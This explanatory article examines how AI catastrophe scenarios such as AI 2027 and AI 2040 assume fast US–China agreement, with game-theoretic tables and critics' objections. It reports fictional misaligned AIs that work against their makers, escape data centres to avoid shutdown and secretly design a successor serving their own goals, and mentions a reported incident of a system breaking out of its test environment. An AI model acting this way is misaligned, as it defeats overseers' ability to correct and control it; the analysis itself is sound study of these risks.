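# Assumptions of rapid coordination in AI catastrophe scenarios and their critics

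## What are AI catastrophe scenarios, and what do critics say they take for granted?

An AI catastrophe scenario is a dated, step-by-step story about how advanced artificial intelligence could lead to a disaster, such as human extinction or permanent dictatorship, or about how people could prevent one. Forecasters, researchers and campaigners write these stories to make the question of what happens once machines outthink people concrete enough to argue over. Governments play a large part in the best-known scenarios, in which officials in Washington and Beijing at some point grasp what the AI companies have built and have to choose between stopping, slowing down together and hurrying. Much of the criticism is about whether real governments would make that choice as the fictional ones do, as fast, and with as little trouble afterwards.

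### Forecasts, warnings and recommendations

Three works dominate the discussion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how an American company might automate AI research and build machines far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. It has one ending in which people lose control and another in which they keep it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tell a story in which a single AI escapes its developer's control and eventually kills everyone. *AI 2040*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026 and written by much the same team as *AI 2027*, describes Plan A, a verified slowdown that the United States and China agree on in 2029 and that delays superintelligence until 2040.

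*AI 2027* is a forecast whose stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and it explicitly makes no recommendations. The team wrote it one period at a time, drawing on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, then scrapped the result and did it again. The year in the title was their single most likely date, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They wrote the happier ending second, by asking what would most plausibly leave humans in control from the same branching point. Unlike the rest of the scenario, this ending is a guess about how things might go well and does not predict that they will.

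In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they wrote the book "to raise an alarm". A warning can still hold if most of its details are wrong, as long as the danger is real and some route leads to it.

The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* mainly a recommendation, but the scenario recommends only carrying out Plan A; what follows from the plan is meant as prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the text of its successor, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America "makes only good choices", while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it has reason to. The authors therefore assume America's good choices rather than deriving them from how the actors would behave. China's consent, by contrast, is supposed to follow from how China would behave, so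 the authors have to justify it.

Dave Friedman reports in his newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, so calling the plan unlikely just agrees with them. Friedman's better objection is that the authors say they use the scenario to stress-test a policy, but nobody can do that by assuming the political change the policy depends on.

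### Superintelligence, compute and takeoff

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. In the AI Futures Project's scenarios, AI reaches this level through a takeoff, or intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise quickly.

The mechanism depends on dividing AI progress into two parts, compute (the computing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems) and better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. *AI 2027* attributes roughly half of recent progress to each. AI systems that do research can speed up algorithmic research without waiting for new chip factories. If that research runs ten times faster while the supply of chips grows at its old pace, overall progress runs about five times faster.

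Sceptics answer that research on algorithms also needs compute, to run experiments. Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, grants that this is partly right but argues that many small gains would compound, and arrives at a takeoff of about a year. He bases that figure on a survey of AI researchers and what he calls armchair attempts to list the possibilities, so it is uncertain. *AI 2027* says that the decisive stretch, which takes about a year in its story, could plausibly go five times faster or slower, which gives a range from about ten weeks to five years. The uncertainty matters politically because few people would expect two governments to negotiate a treaty in ten weeks, while a treaty within five years is more plausible. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both scenarios, described the aim of Plan A in Axios' *First look* (2026) as spreading the change over perhaps a decade instead of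 a single year.

Compute also explains why the scenarios involve so few actors. By August 2027 in *AI 2027*, American companies hold 70 percent of the world's AI compute, including 20 percent held by the leading company, and China holds 10 percent. Only a few firms design the chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and Alexander counts only a few factories able to make them, such as those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. If compute decides who can build superintelligence, few parties have to agree. A fast takeoff would reduce the number further, since Alexander expects it to leave no time for legislation or a grassroots campaign. Decisions would then fall to company leaders, their safety researchers and their rank-and-file staff.

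Friedman thinks the list is too short, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and leverage, and each would want something in return for joining a deal.

### Why two sides can both want restraint and still race

In this literature, a race is a competition between companies or states in which each hurries because it fears the others will get ahead. Alexander explains this fear by analogy with nuclear weapons. A country that expects its rival to reach superintelligence first, even by three months, may expect to lose every later conflict. It therefore has a reason to give in or to try something desperate beforehand, such as striking the rival's data centres.

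Coordination means making separate decisions fit together so that everyone prefers the result to what they would get by acting alone. A small table shows why it can fail even when nobody is stupid or malicious. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to restrain AI development or to race. The numbers are illustrative. Higher is better, and the American result comes first in each cell.

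| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

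Promises do not solve this problem, because each side gains by breaking its promise. A deal has to make cheating visible and leave the cheater worse off. This is why so much of Plan A concerns verification, or ways for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement. It is also why the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement in which each power can disable the other's AI data centres. The aim is to reduce the payoff for cheating from 4 to well below 3.

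Companies face the same dilemma. In *AI 2027*, a safety team wants to shelve a model that it suspects of working against its makers, but the company's leaders hesitate because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

All of this assumes that the winner keeps control of what it builds, which many scenario writers doubt. Suppose instead that both governments believe that if either of them races, there is an even chance of a loss of control, which is worth 0 to everybody. The payoffs in every cell except mutual restraint are then halved.

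| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

A government is no longer tempted to race against a restrained rival, because racing now gets it 2 and restraint gets it 3. It still has reason to fear holding back against a rival that races, because holding back gets it 0.5 and racing gets it 1. Two outcomes are now stable, both sides restraining or both racing, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. On these numbers, a government does better by holding back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in three chance of doing the same. More generally, let *p* be the chance that a race ends in ruin. The temptation to race against a restrained rival disappears once *p* passes 1/4. Above that point, a government does better by holding back if it thinks the chance of its rival's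 restraint is greater than (1 − *p*)/(3*p*), which is under 4 percent when *p* = 0.9.

But both governments have to expect ruin. If only Washington does, the payoffs in the first table still apply to Beijing, so Beijing races whatever Washington does, and Washington's best reply is to race as well. A scenario that ends in restraint therefore needs either a deal strong enough to bind governments that do not fear ruin or an event that makes both governments fear it.

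The tables also leave out disagreement over which form of restraint to adopt. The options differ in who keeps the lead, who sees whose research and who sets the limits. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, and it can be empty even when the parties face a common danger. Friedman argues that the terms most attractive to Beijing, access to algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse.

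### Too much cooperation, or too little?

Critics say that in AI catastrophe scenarios, agreement comes too quickly, governments carry it out without friction, and events prove the authors right.

Critics of the speed say that rivals go from hostility to a signed deal because the plot requires it, without the bargaining that their interests would force on them. The AI Futures Project has already conceded this for the United States, since good American choices are part of the premise. The criticism is stronger for China. Alexander says China would sign because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn is unsure that China will fall behind, or that it would believe it had. 1a3orn also doubts that a rising and confident power would decide within a few years that it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history.

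The complaint about friction is separate from the one about speed, because a deal could take twenty years to negotiate and still work implausibly well once signed. Friedman points out that private firms own the American laboratories and data centres, that Congress controls the money, that courts hear property claims and that the Senate must consent to formal treaties. These constraints would remain even if the president were frightened. 1a3orn notes that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments. When they disagree over a new research method in the scenario's 2031, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten until Xi gives way. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better arrangement if somebody proposed one.

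The remaining charge is vindication, a turn in a story where events persuade the other characters that the authors' view was right. Often the event is a warning shot, a serious but survivable AI incident that might move people to act. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics, which treats disagreement as a lack of information. But Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that they share. The second table shows that restraint is much easier once both sides fear ruin, which is why writers are drawn to such turns.

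People can make this criticism and still believe the danger is real. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone, call it a fantasy that a large enough shock would suddenly make the world work properly.

Other critics argue instead that the stories exaggerate rivalry. They think leaders in both countries have plenty to fear from AI at home, from lost jobs to threats to their own power, and may slow it down without a treaty. In their view, talk of a race makes racing look like the default and restraint look naive. These critics dispute the numbers in the first table. If a side loses a little more than one point whenever it races, because of the trouble it causes itself, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. Alexander's nuclear analogy gives their view some support. Alexander says the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviet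 Union in 1947, when only America had nuclear weapons. Alexander calls the logic sound, but the United States did not act on it.

A single scenario can be criticized for assuming too little cooperation at one point and too much at another. In *AI 2027*, Chinese overtures about arms control "lead nowhere" in August 2027, and a critic might say that this assumes too little cooperation. Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, objects to the later slowdown ending because he thinks it relies on "wildly optimistic miracles", and he finds only the race ending realistic. *AI 2040* is open to both criticisms too. Its two governments distrust each other so much that they need to account for nearly every AI chip on earth, yet they keep their agreement for a decade. A reader could believe that such governments would have slowed down earlier for their own reasons, and also that they would have been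 too suspicious to make the agreement last.

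## What do the best-known scenarios assume about agreement?

The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which a single AI escapes and kills everyone, requires little agreement. By contrast, both endings of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* depend on a settlement between America and China or between their AIs, and the project's *AI 2040* requires a series of agreements over eleven years.

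### Slowing down in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads AI development. By October 2027 its safety staff suspect its newest system, Agent-4, of working against them, and an insider tells the press. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a different ending for each choice. In the race ending, the committee settles for quick fixes and keeps using it. In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, and OpenBrain builds new systems whose reasoning people can read.

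In the scenario, China is only two months behind, which leaves little time to slow down. Washington makes a delay possible by pooling the chips of the leading American companies under OpenBrain, and outside researchers come in to check its work. Because American companies together hold seven times China's computing power, a project with most of their chips can lose a few months without falling behind.

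The new systems are safe, so the committee gains command of a superintelligence and uses that power well. China's AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, but it is weaker than the American one and agrees to help in return for resources in distant space. By then, companies have handed their chips to a competitor, a handful of powerful people have shared control of the world without turning on each other, and a hostile AI has accepted a minority share of resources.

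Max Harms, writing for MIRI, expects most of this to fail. He sees no clear leader among the American companies and thinks they distrust each other too much to combine unless the White House forces them. Even then, he expects employees' loyalty to their own firms and chief executives to get in the way. He also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. He thinks people used to leading other people would call for better oversight rather than conclude that they need a fundamentally different kind of mind. He holds this view tentatively, since someone with more of an engineer's outlook, such as Elon Musk or Sam Altman, might influence Trump or Xi.

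Harms thinks the slowdown would go wrong even if the leaders were worried. If one country stopped and went back to older models, the other would overtake it. If both stopped, enthusiasts would take the models to third countries and start again there. He thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to get. He expects both governments to cheat anyway, by doing research in secret while appearing to cooperate. He also finds American politics in this ending too calm. If the government were this involved and AI were going at all well, he expects Trump would try for a third term, and the resulting split would break the cooperation.

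One of Harms's objections is that Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027*, so it will know that a committee might shut it down and will escape from its data centres beforehand. The committee's decision would then be irrelevant.

Most of these are forecasts about how particular people would behave, and Harms offers little evidence for them beyond his own reading of those people. His point about overtaking is easier to check against the scenario, because it depends on chips. With seven times China's computing power, an American project could pause and keep its lead. Harms, however, would not be surprised if China were level or even ahead by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for fewer chips. In that case the Americans would have no time to spare. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much hardware matters, rather than how people would behave. Harms does grant that agreement gets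 easier once both countries have centralised their AI programmes. He calls the ending an exercise in hope, and thinks such exercises are worth writing as long as readers know what they are.

### A bargain between machines

In the race ending, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and China's AI is just as disloyal to Beijing. As the two countries move towards war, the AIs help their governments negotiate a peace treaty in 2029. Under the treaty, the AIs design a joint successor that is supposed to keep the peace but actually serves their goals rather than those of either government. Even this ending, in which everyone dies, therefore includes a treaty between Washington and Beijing, although its signatories misunderstand what they are agreeing to.

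Harms has little faith in coordination between humans, but he accepts this part. He thinks superintelligences in that position could probably design a successor that divides the resources fairly, and that the treaty might come a year sooner.

But combining two sets of goals in a new mind could be as hard for the AIs as alignment is for people. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, called it a "deep unsolved problem" for people to make a mind that is smarter than they are and shares their values. An AI that designs a smarter successor has the same problem. Agent-4 avoids it by building Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4 and leaving the details for later. Two AIs could not do this so easily, because a successor that has to protect both of them needs a rule for when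 their interests clash. Each would also have to reveal its goals to a rival with strong reason to lie about its own, and hand over power before it could be certain what the successor would do with it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the stronger AI would win a war 80 percent of the time, and that the fighting would destroy 20 percent of everything worth having. War is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the stronger AI and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the weaker one. If a joint successor were certain to honour the bargain, both sides would prefer to war any split that gave the stronger AI between 64 and 84 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that the successor serves neither of them, the acceptable range shrinks to between about 71 and 82 percent. At 20 percent it disappears, because building the successor is then as wasteful as fighting. So the merger makes sense only if the AIs think its chance of failure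 is smaller than the share of value a war would destroy. A war between superintelligences might be very destructive, which strengthens the case for merging, but the AIs would still need to be good at alignment.

The other objection is that it would be hard for the AIs to keep a plot going across two countries and an enormous number of copies without a leak or mutiny exposing it. Harms calls *AI 2027* "unrealistically smooth" in general, and two problems he expects in AI workforces would apply to such a plot. Combining the work of many AI workers might take exponentially more computing power as their number grows. An idea might also spread among some copies like an infection, as they try to talk each other out of their instructions.

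These problems would affect early, incoherent systems most. Harms expects later systems to try to make themselves more coherent, and the plotters in the story are superintelligent by 2029. He also expects them to be persuasive enough to win over most of the public and many leaders. Discovering the plot would matter less if few people listened to those who discovered it.

The bargain is still sensitive to the starting assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but changes two main assumptions and several smaller ones. In it, alignment is slightly easier, the American government reacts somewhat more competently, and AI manipulation plays a larger part. These changes lead to a very different story.

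### From the 2028 election to the 2040 handover

In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. Hamamoto (2026) summarises the plot in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but it barely changes the race. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. *AI 2040* leaves open who wins. Kokotajlo explained in an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the winner simply carries out the policy they campaigned on.

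In 2029 the new president calls for an end to "this mad race toward superintelligence" and invites other countries to cooperate, and China accepts. Training of new models stops, though existing ones keep running. The owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. At first, only companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, costing about $100 million, are covered by the declarations. Within a year the declarations cover every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power, or roughly 2,800 H100s. By then most countries have joined a group called the Consortium.

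About 1 percent of the computing power sold has no traceable owner, mostly because smugglers kept no records or companies retired old chips. Investigators find half of this in data centres visible on satellite images. For the remaining 0.5 percent, the two governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander puts the missing share slightly higher, at 1.5 percent of existing chips. He reports the team's calculation that a secret project with these chips would need more than ten years to reach its own intelligence explosion. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose in about that time.

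Research resumes openly in 2030. Washington and Beijing raise their common ceiling on AI capabilities, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments also agree to divide computing power and robots, with 35 percent going to the United States, 20 percent to China and 45 percent to everybody else. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the Consortium stops making it more capable and spends the next few years learning to make stronger systems safe.

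In 2040, the handover gives AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, while people keep the "policy layer". A president still runs the country from day to day, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and will refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. Officials entrust so many institutions to AIs that humans could no longer shut them all down. The AIs move on to superintelligence only after this. Alexander says they start so soon mainly to keep the story moving, and that people should let them wait until 2100 if they think they need that long.

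The 2040 handover has had less attention than the 2029 deal, but it requires more of both governments. They could expel the foreign inspectors they let in under the 2029 deal, whereas in 2040 they permanently give up final control of their own nuclear weapons. Alexander argues that by this stage the AIs are demonstrably trustworthy, and the remaining dangers, such as war or a breakdown of the deal, come from people. Both governments would have to believe this at about the same time, based on evidence produced largely by AIs.

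Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than leaders signing a treaty and going home. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he compared this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together continuously while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. Such an arrangement would make the first signature less important and give the two governments many more occasions to fall out.

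### What the authors assume and what they derive

This story depends heavily on the premise that America chooses wisely. In an appendix that Hamamoto summarises, the authors imagine a president who promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to China and others. The deal fails because Washington will not let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. In the main story, Washington lets them in, which removes that obstacle.

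The AI Futures Project gives reasons why China would consent to an enforced tie. In its scenario, officials in Beijing have already been worrying about lost jobs, social unrest and AI that nobody can control. They also fear what America might do to China if it reached superintelligence first. By 2029 America has a large lead in both models and chips, and the chips make the lead grow, so a tie would suit Beijing.

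So the argument depends on China being behind and knowing it. An AI Futures Project author conceded, in reply to 1a3orn, that the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or if it failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The author added that America would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind generally has more to gain from one than the leader.

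That rule creates a problem for Plan A. The further behind China is, the easier it is to explain why China would agree and the harder it is to explain why America would. Plan A explains China's consent but assumes America's, although America has more reason to refuse. One possible reply is that American leaders have their own reasons to agree, since losing control of superintelligence would be as bad for the winner as for anyone else. But then America's consent depends on its leaders sharing that view of the danger, which Plan A also assumes when it posits a wise government.

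The distinction between assumption and prediction gets harder to follow after 2029. The events after adoption are presented as predictions, but they are largely further decisions, which could equally be assumptions.

| Step | Who has to agree | Why they agree in the story |
|---|---|---|
| 2029: America proposes a deal | The president and enough of Washington | The authors assume it |
| 2029: China accepts | The Chinese leadership | The authors argue for it from China's fears and its weaker position |
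| 2029: other countries join | Most of the world | They get access to AI, data centres and a share of the wealth |
| 2030–2035: a common limit on AI rises slowly | American and Chinese regulators, and at times their leaders | Bargaining, which happens to produce cautious decisions |
| 2035: capabilities stop rising | The Consortium | Caution, though the authors leave unclear whether they assume or predict it |
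| 2040: AIs get the last word on nuclear weapons | Every nuclear power that takes part | Years of evidence that the AIs are trustworthy |

1a3orn complains that the Consortium makes one wise choice after another, and that a reader cannot tell whether this is a prediction of how a body dominated by two rival powers would behave or only a hope. If the 2035 pause is part of the plan, its success is an assumption, but if it is a prediction, it needs an explanation of why neither government insists on going further.

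Alexander partly explains the politics of the 2030s by saying that AI forecasters become good enough for voters and politicians to trust their advice, which is to carry on with the plan. He calls this the authors' "excuse" for all the political will in that part of the story. The explanation is somewhat plausible, because better forecasts could settle disputes about what a policy would do, but even a perfect forecast would not settle a dispute over who should get 35 percent and who should get 20.

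### The authors' own odds

The AI Futures Project described Plan A at its launch as "plausible enough to aim for". Five of the six authors gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and Hamamoto reports that all five thought a race at nearly full speed was most likely, at 25 to 50 percent. Friedman reports that the project also estimated about a 48 percent chance that the deal would fall apart or be seriously impaired within ten years.

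If 48 percent of such deals fail within ten years, 52 percent last. The chance that governments adopt Plan A and that it then lasts ten years is the product of the two probabilities:

- at the low end, 0.03 × 0.52 = 0.016, or about 2 percent
- at the high end, 0.15 × 0.52 = 0.078, or about 8 percent

If the authors' 48 percent risk over ten years is the same every year, the deal survives each year with probability 0.52^(1/10), or about 0.937, which is a yearly risk of about 6 percent. At this rate, a deal signed by both governments in 2029 has a 68 percent chance of surviving to the pause in 2035 and a 49 percent chance of surviving to the handover in 2040, the last chapter of the story.

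A constant rate is only a simplifying assumption. The risk might be highest at the start, while inspectors are still looking for chips, or it might jump whenever a new president takes office. It might also rise towards the end, as the reward for cheating gets closer.

The calculation also applies the same 52 percent to every author, although an author who gives adoption a 15 percent chance may well be more hopeful about durability than one who gives it 3 percent. And it counts a seriously impaired deal as a failure, though such a deal might still have provided several useful years.

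If the deal collapsed, the world could also be worse off than if nobody had signed. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that after a few years of the deal the world might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as at the start. He guesses that ten times as much would make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times faster. At the tenfold speed, a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2029 would take about five weeks. Plan A therefore includes a way for each side to destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down.

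Lasting ten years also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Eli Lifland, who wrote the project's comparison of the plans, estimates that an attempt at Plan A has a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future. He says he is very much not confident in the precise numbers.

The 72 percent is higher than the 52 percent chance of the deal lasting. If the two estimates describe the same set of attempts, at least 20 of the 72 percentage points must come from deals that broke down or ran into serious trouble, even if every lasting deal ended safely. Lifland would have to expect at least four in ten such deals to end without a takeover. So the authors seem to value Plan A partly for what it would achieve before it failed, which the 2 to 8 percent does not measure.

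Kokotajlo has become a little more hopeful since publication. In a Lawfare interview on August 3, 2026, the host said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut his estimate for the full-speed race from 30 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures. The host linked the change to a July incident in which an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and hacked outsiders. If the chance of a deal lasting is still 52 percent, the new estimate implies about a 9 percent chance that a deal is adopted and survives ten years. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising their interview from the previous week, give the authors' range as 5 to 20 percent, but that covers "Plan A (or something like it)", a broader target. The published range was still 3 to 15 percent when Hamamoto checked it in late October.

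Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about the order of events. In *AI 2040*, nothing important happens in American regulation until the deal with China, which he called a possible regret when he spoke to Lawfare. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because China is more likely to join a system that already exists and because Americans want regulation whatever China does. The first agreement in the story would then be among Americans, a kind of agreement that *AI 2040* assumes but does not explain.

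## Would the United States and China accept such a deal, and could they carry it out?

Even if America regulates its own companies first, Plan A later requires a deal with China. For a decade, each government has to prefer that deal to racing. Each also has to let the other's inspectors into its data centres and make its own companies comply with the deal.

### When is there anything to agree on?

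Suppose a slowdown deal would be worth 100 points to the two countries together, where points stand for wealth, security and influence over how AI develops. Without a deal, the United States expects to end up with 55 points and China expects 25. Each will accept any share at least as large as what it expects without a deal, so an American share from 55 to 75 suits both. If China grows more confident and expects 50 without a deal, the two governments want at least 105 points between them, and no division of 100 points can satisfy both.

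| Situation | US expects without a deal | China expects without a deal | US shares that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| China thinks it is losing | 55 | 25 | 55 to 75 |
| China is confident | 55 | 50 | None |
| China is confident, but both see a 20 percent risk that racing ruins everyone | 44 | 40 | 44 to 60 |
| China is confident, and only the US sees that risk | 44 | 50 | 44 to 50 |

The last two rows assume that the deal itself is safe, which makes it look better than it is. With a confident China, about a 5 percent chance of ruin is enough to reopen the bargaining range if both governments believe in the risk, and about 9 percent if only Washington does. Fear on one side achieves nothing in a race where nobody can enforce a promise. If a deal can be enforced, that fear can help the two sides reach one, but the frightened side settles for less. American officials who were terrified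 of their own AI would therefore have a good reason not to tell the Chinese.

Kokotajlo thinks Americans should put a low value on racing in any case. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to go off on their owners, whereas he thinks AIs built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on theirs. Superintelligence would also be extremely effective in domestic power struggles, while a president can't use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator at home. If Americans accepted this, the 55 in the example would be far too high. But whether there is a bargaining range depends on what the negotiators believe, and most of them may not share Kokotajlo's estimate.

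### Terms that only one capital likes

Friedman argues that in a real negotiation, Washington would be most likely to refuse the terms that would attract Beijing. Friedman thinks a deal that kept America decisively ahead would do no better, because Beijing would regard it as containment enforced by technology.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a similar argument by a commentator called Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality in AI but would never accept a deal that made American superiority permanent. Mowshowitz concedes that if Yishan is right, there is probably no deal that both countries would accept. He adds that even a maximally wise American government would want a lot in return for equality.

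Mowshowitz still doesn't rule out a deal. Peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible before they were signed. During the pandemic, governments locked down whole countries and handed out trillions in cash, which almost nobody had thought likely a few months earlier. He also expects the gains from a deal to be very large if AI is as capable as the scenario supposes, and large gains tend to make agreement more likely.

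The pandemic is a weak precedent here, because governments could order lockdowns without a rival's consent. Peace treaties are a better one, though people remember signed treaties more easily than those that were never signed. The point about large gains is the strongest of these, since large gains make it more likely that there is a range of deals both sides would accept. They don't help if each side thinks it would gain more by winning.

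1a3orn suspects that China may think so. The United States leads in the quality of AI models by perhaps eight months, and 1a3orn isn't sure that this would be enough to dominate China. Meanwhile, China leads in electric cars, batteries, solar panels, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. Its government might reasonably doubt that it needs foreign inspectors to avoid decline.

Kokotajlo's reply, that a stronger China would make America keener on a deal, works only if the two governments revise their expectations together. If China grows more confident and America stays as confident as before, no deal is possible. In the example, once China expects 50, America has to lower its expectation from 55 to 50 before the two can agree. Kokotajlo thought his disagreement with 1a3orn was probably small, since neither is sure whether China will catch up.

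### A deal that changes who is stronger

The two countries may fail to reach a deal even if there are terms both would accept today. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason states fight wars when a settlement would leave both better off. If a settlement will make one state stronger, that state can promise not to demand more later, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong enough to break it. The other state may then prefer to fight at once. Fearon's examples include Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected the next demand to be harder to resist.

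Suppose America and China agree to split the 100 points 65 to 35. Over the next five years the deal lets China catch up, so that without it China could now expect 45 points and America 40. China then asks to renegotiate. America's share could now be anywhere between 40 and 55, and if they settle on the midpoint, America gets 47.5, which is less than the 55 it expected from refusing the original deal. An American government that foresees this won't sign, even though both countries would have preferred the original split to no deal.

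China could solve the problem by giving America something at the start that is worth at least 7.5 points and that China could never take back. China would still come out well ahead. But in *AI 2040* the biggest gain, a safe superintelligence, comes at the very end, and it is hard to see what China could hand over in 2029 to make up for America getting a worse share of it.

Plan A deliberately shifts power in this way. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, researcher Tom Davidson points out that America has ten times China's computing power before the deal but less than twice as much by 2040, while public research lets Chinese firms catch up on algorithms. If the deal then collapsed into a race, Davidson thinks China could well win because of its industrial strength, and he fears that this would leave the whole world under one dictator. He still judges that Plan A reduces the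 risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

The plan partly addresses this problem. Each country keeps some chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach and in roughly the pre-deal proportions. If the agreement breaks down, each side destroys the data centres the other has built since the deal, and America regains its ten-to-one advantage. China would therefore gain less by threatening to walk out. But it would keep the algorithms and much of the chip technology it had learned, so the old balance would be only partly restored. The plan also depends on governments being willing to destroy the data centres.

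### What Beijing says and does

Chinese statements support both the hopeful and the sceptical reading. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025) reports that Xi Jinping called AI "a strategic technology" at an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. He also warned of unprecedented risks and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. A government can want AI to be both powerful and under control, and both aims are compatible with a national programme that answers to the Party and to nobody abroad.

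The Party's actions look more like a race. Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) as a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning. The city of Beijing and the science ministry have backed an institute devoted to it since 2020. Johnson thinks success would close the gap with American firms and tie the resulting models to the Party's rule. On this account, Chinese leaders already understand the technology's importance and have drawn a different conclusion from the one Plan A needs.

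China's dependence on foreign chips is a large part of its reason to sign, but it is working to end that dependence. Jamestown describes a decade-long push for self-reliance in designing and making semiconductors. In March 2026 the government released its 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030 and so covers the year of the fictional deal. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that this is the first such plan since America and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. If the push succeeds, China will expect to gain more by refusing the deal.

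There is some interest in cooperation. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University argues that the two countries should develop and govern AI together. Since October 2019 it has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington. The experts who take part cannot bind their governments. Their published results, which include three reports on what AI terms mean, are useful groundwork but fall far short of the two countries inspecting each other's data centres.

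Opinion in Washington is no more encouraging. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, calls advanced Chinese AI a serious and growing threat and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. A president who wanted to help such firms catch up would have to respond to reports like this one.

The AI Futures Project admits that it is guessing about much of this. The day after the scenario came out, it published *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, which says the team knows much more about AI than about the politics of AI. The document asks specialists to work out how the Chinese Communist Party would respond to such a deal, and whether an easier version, such as sharing filtered information about research instead of publishing everything, would keep most of the benefits.

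### What inspectors would check

Verification starts with new chips. The United States and China would tell the few companies that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would watch the factories. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the United States already controls chip sales to some extent, so the main change would be letting China take part.

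Most chips already in use sit in data centres that are hard to hide because they are so large and use so much electricity, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. The two governments would move nearly all of these chips into licensed buildings that Alexander calls "whitesites", where the other side's auditors could check what the machines were doing.

The most difficult part is seeing what happens inside data centres. Under Plan A, companies would publish what goes on in the data centres where they train frontier models, while those that serve customers would stay private. Inspectors therefore need equipment that shows whether a private data centre is only running existing models or secretly training a new one, without exposing the rest of what it does. In July 2026 Alexander thought this equipment was one to two years from being ready. A summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's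 author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the cost of the first hardware at a few billion dollars and says it would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

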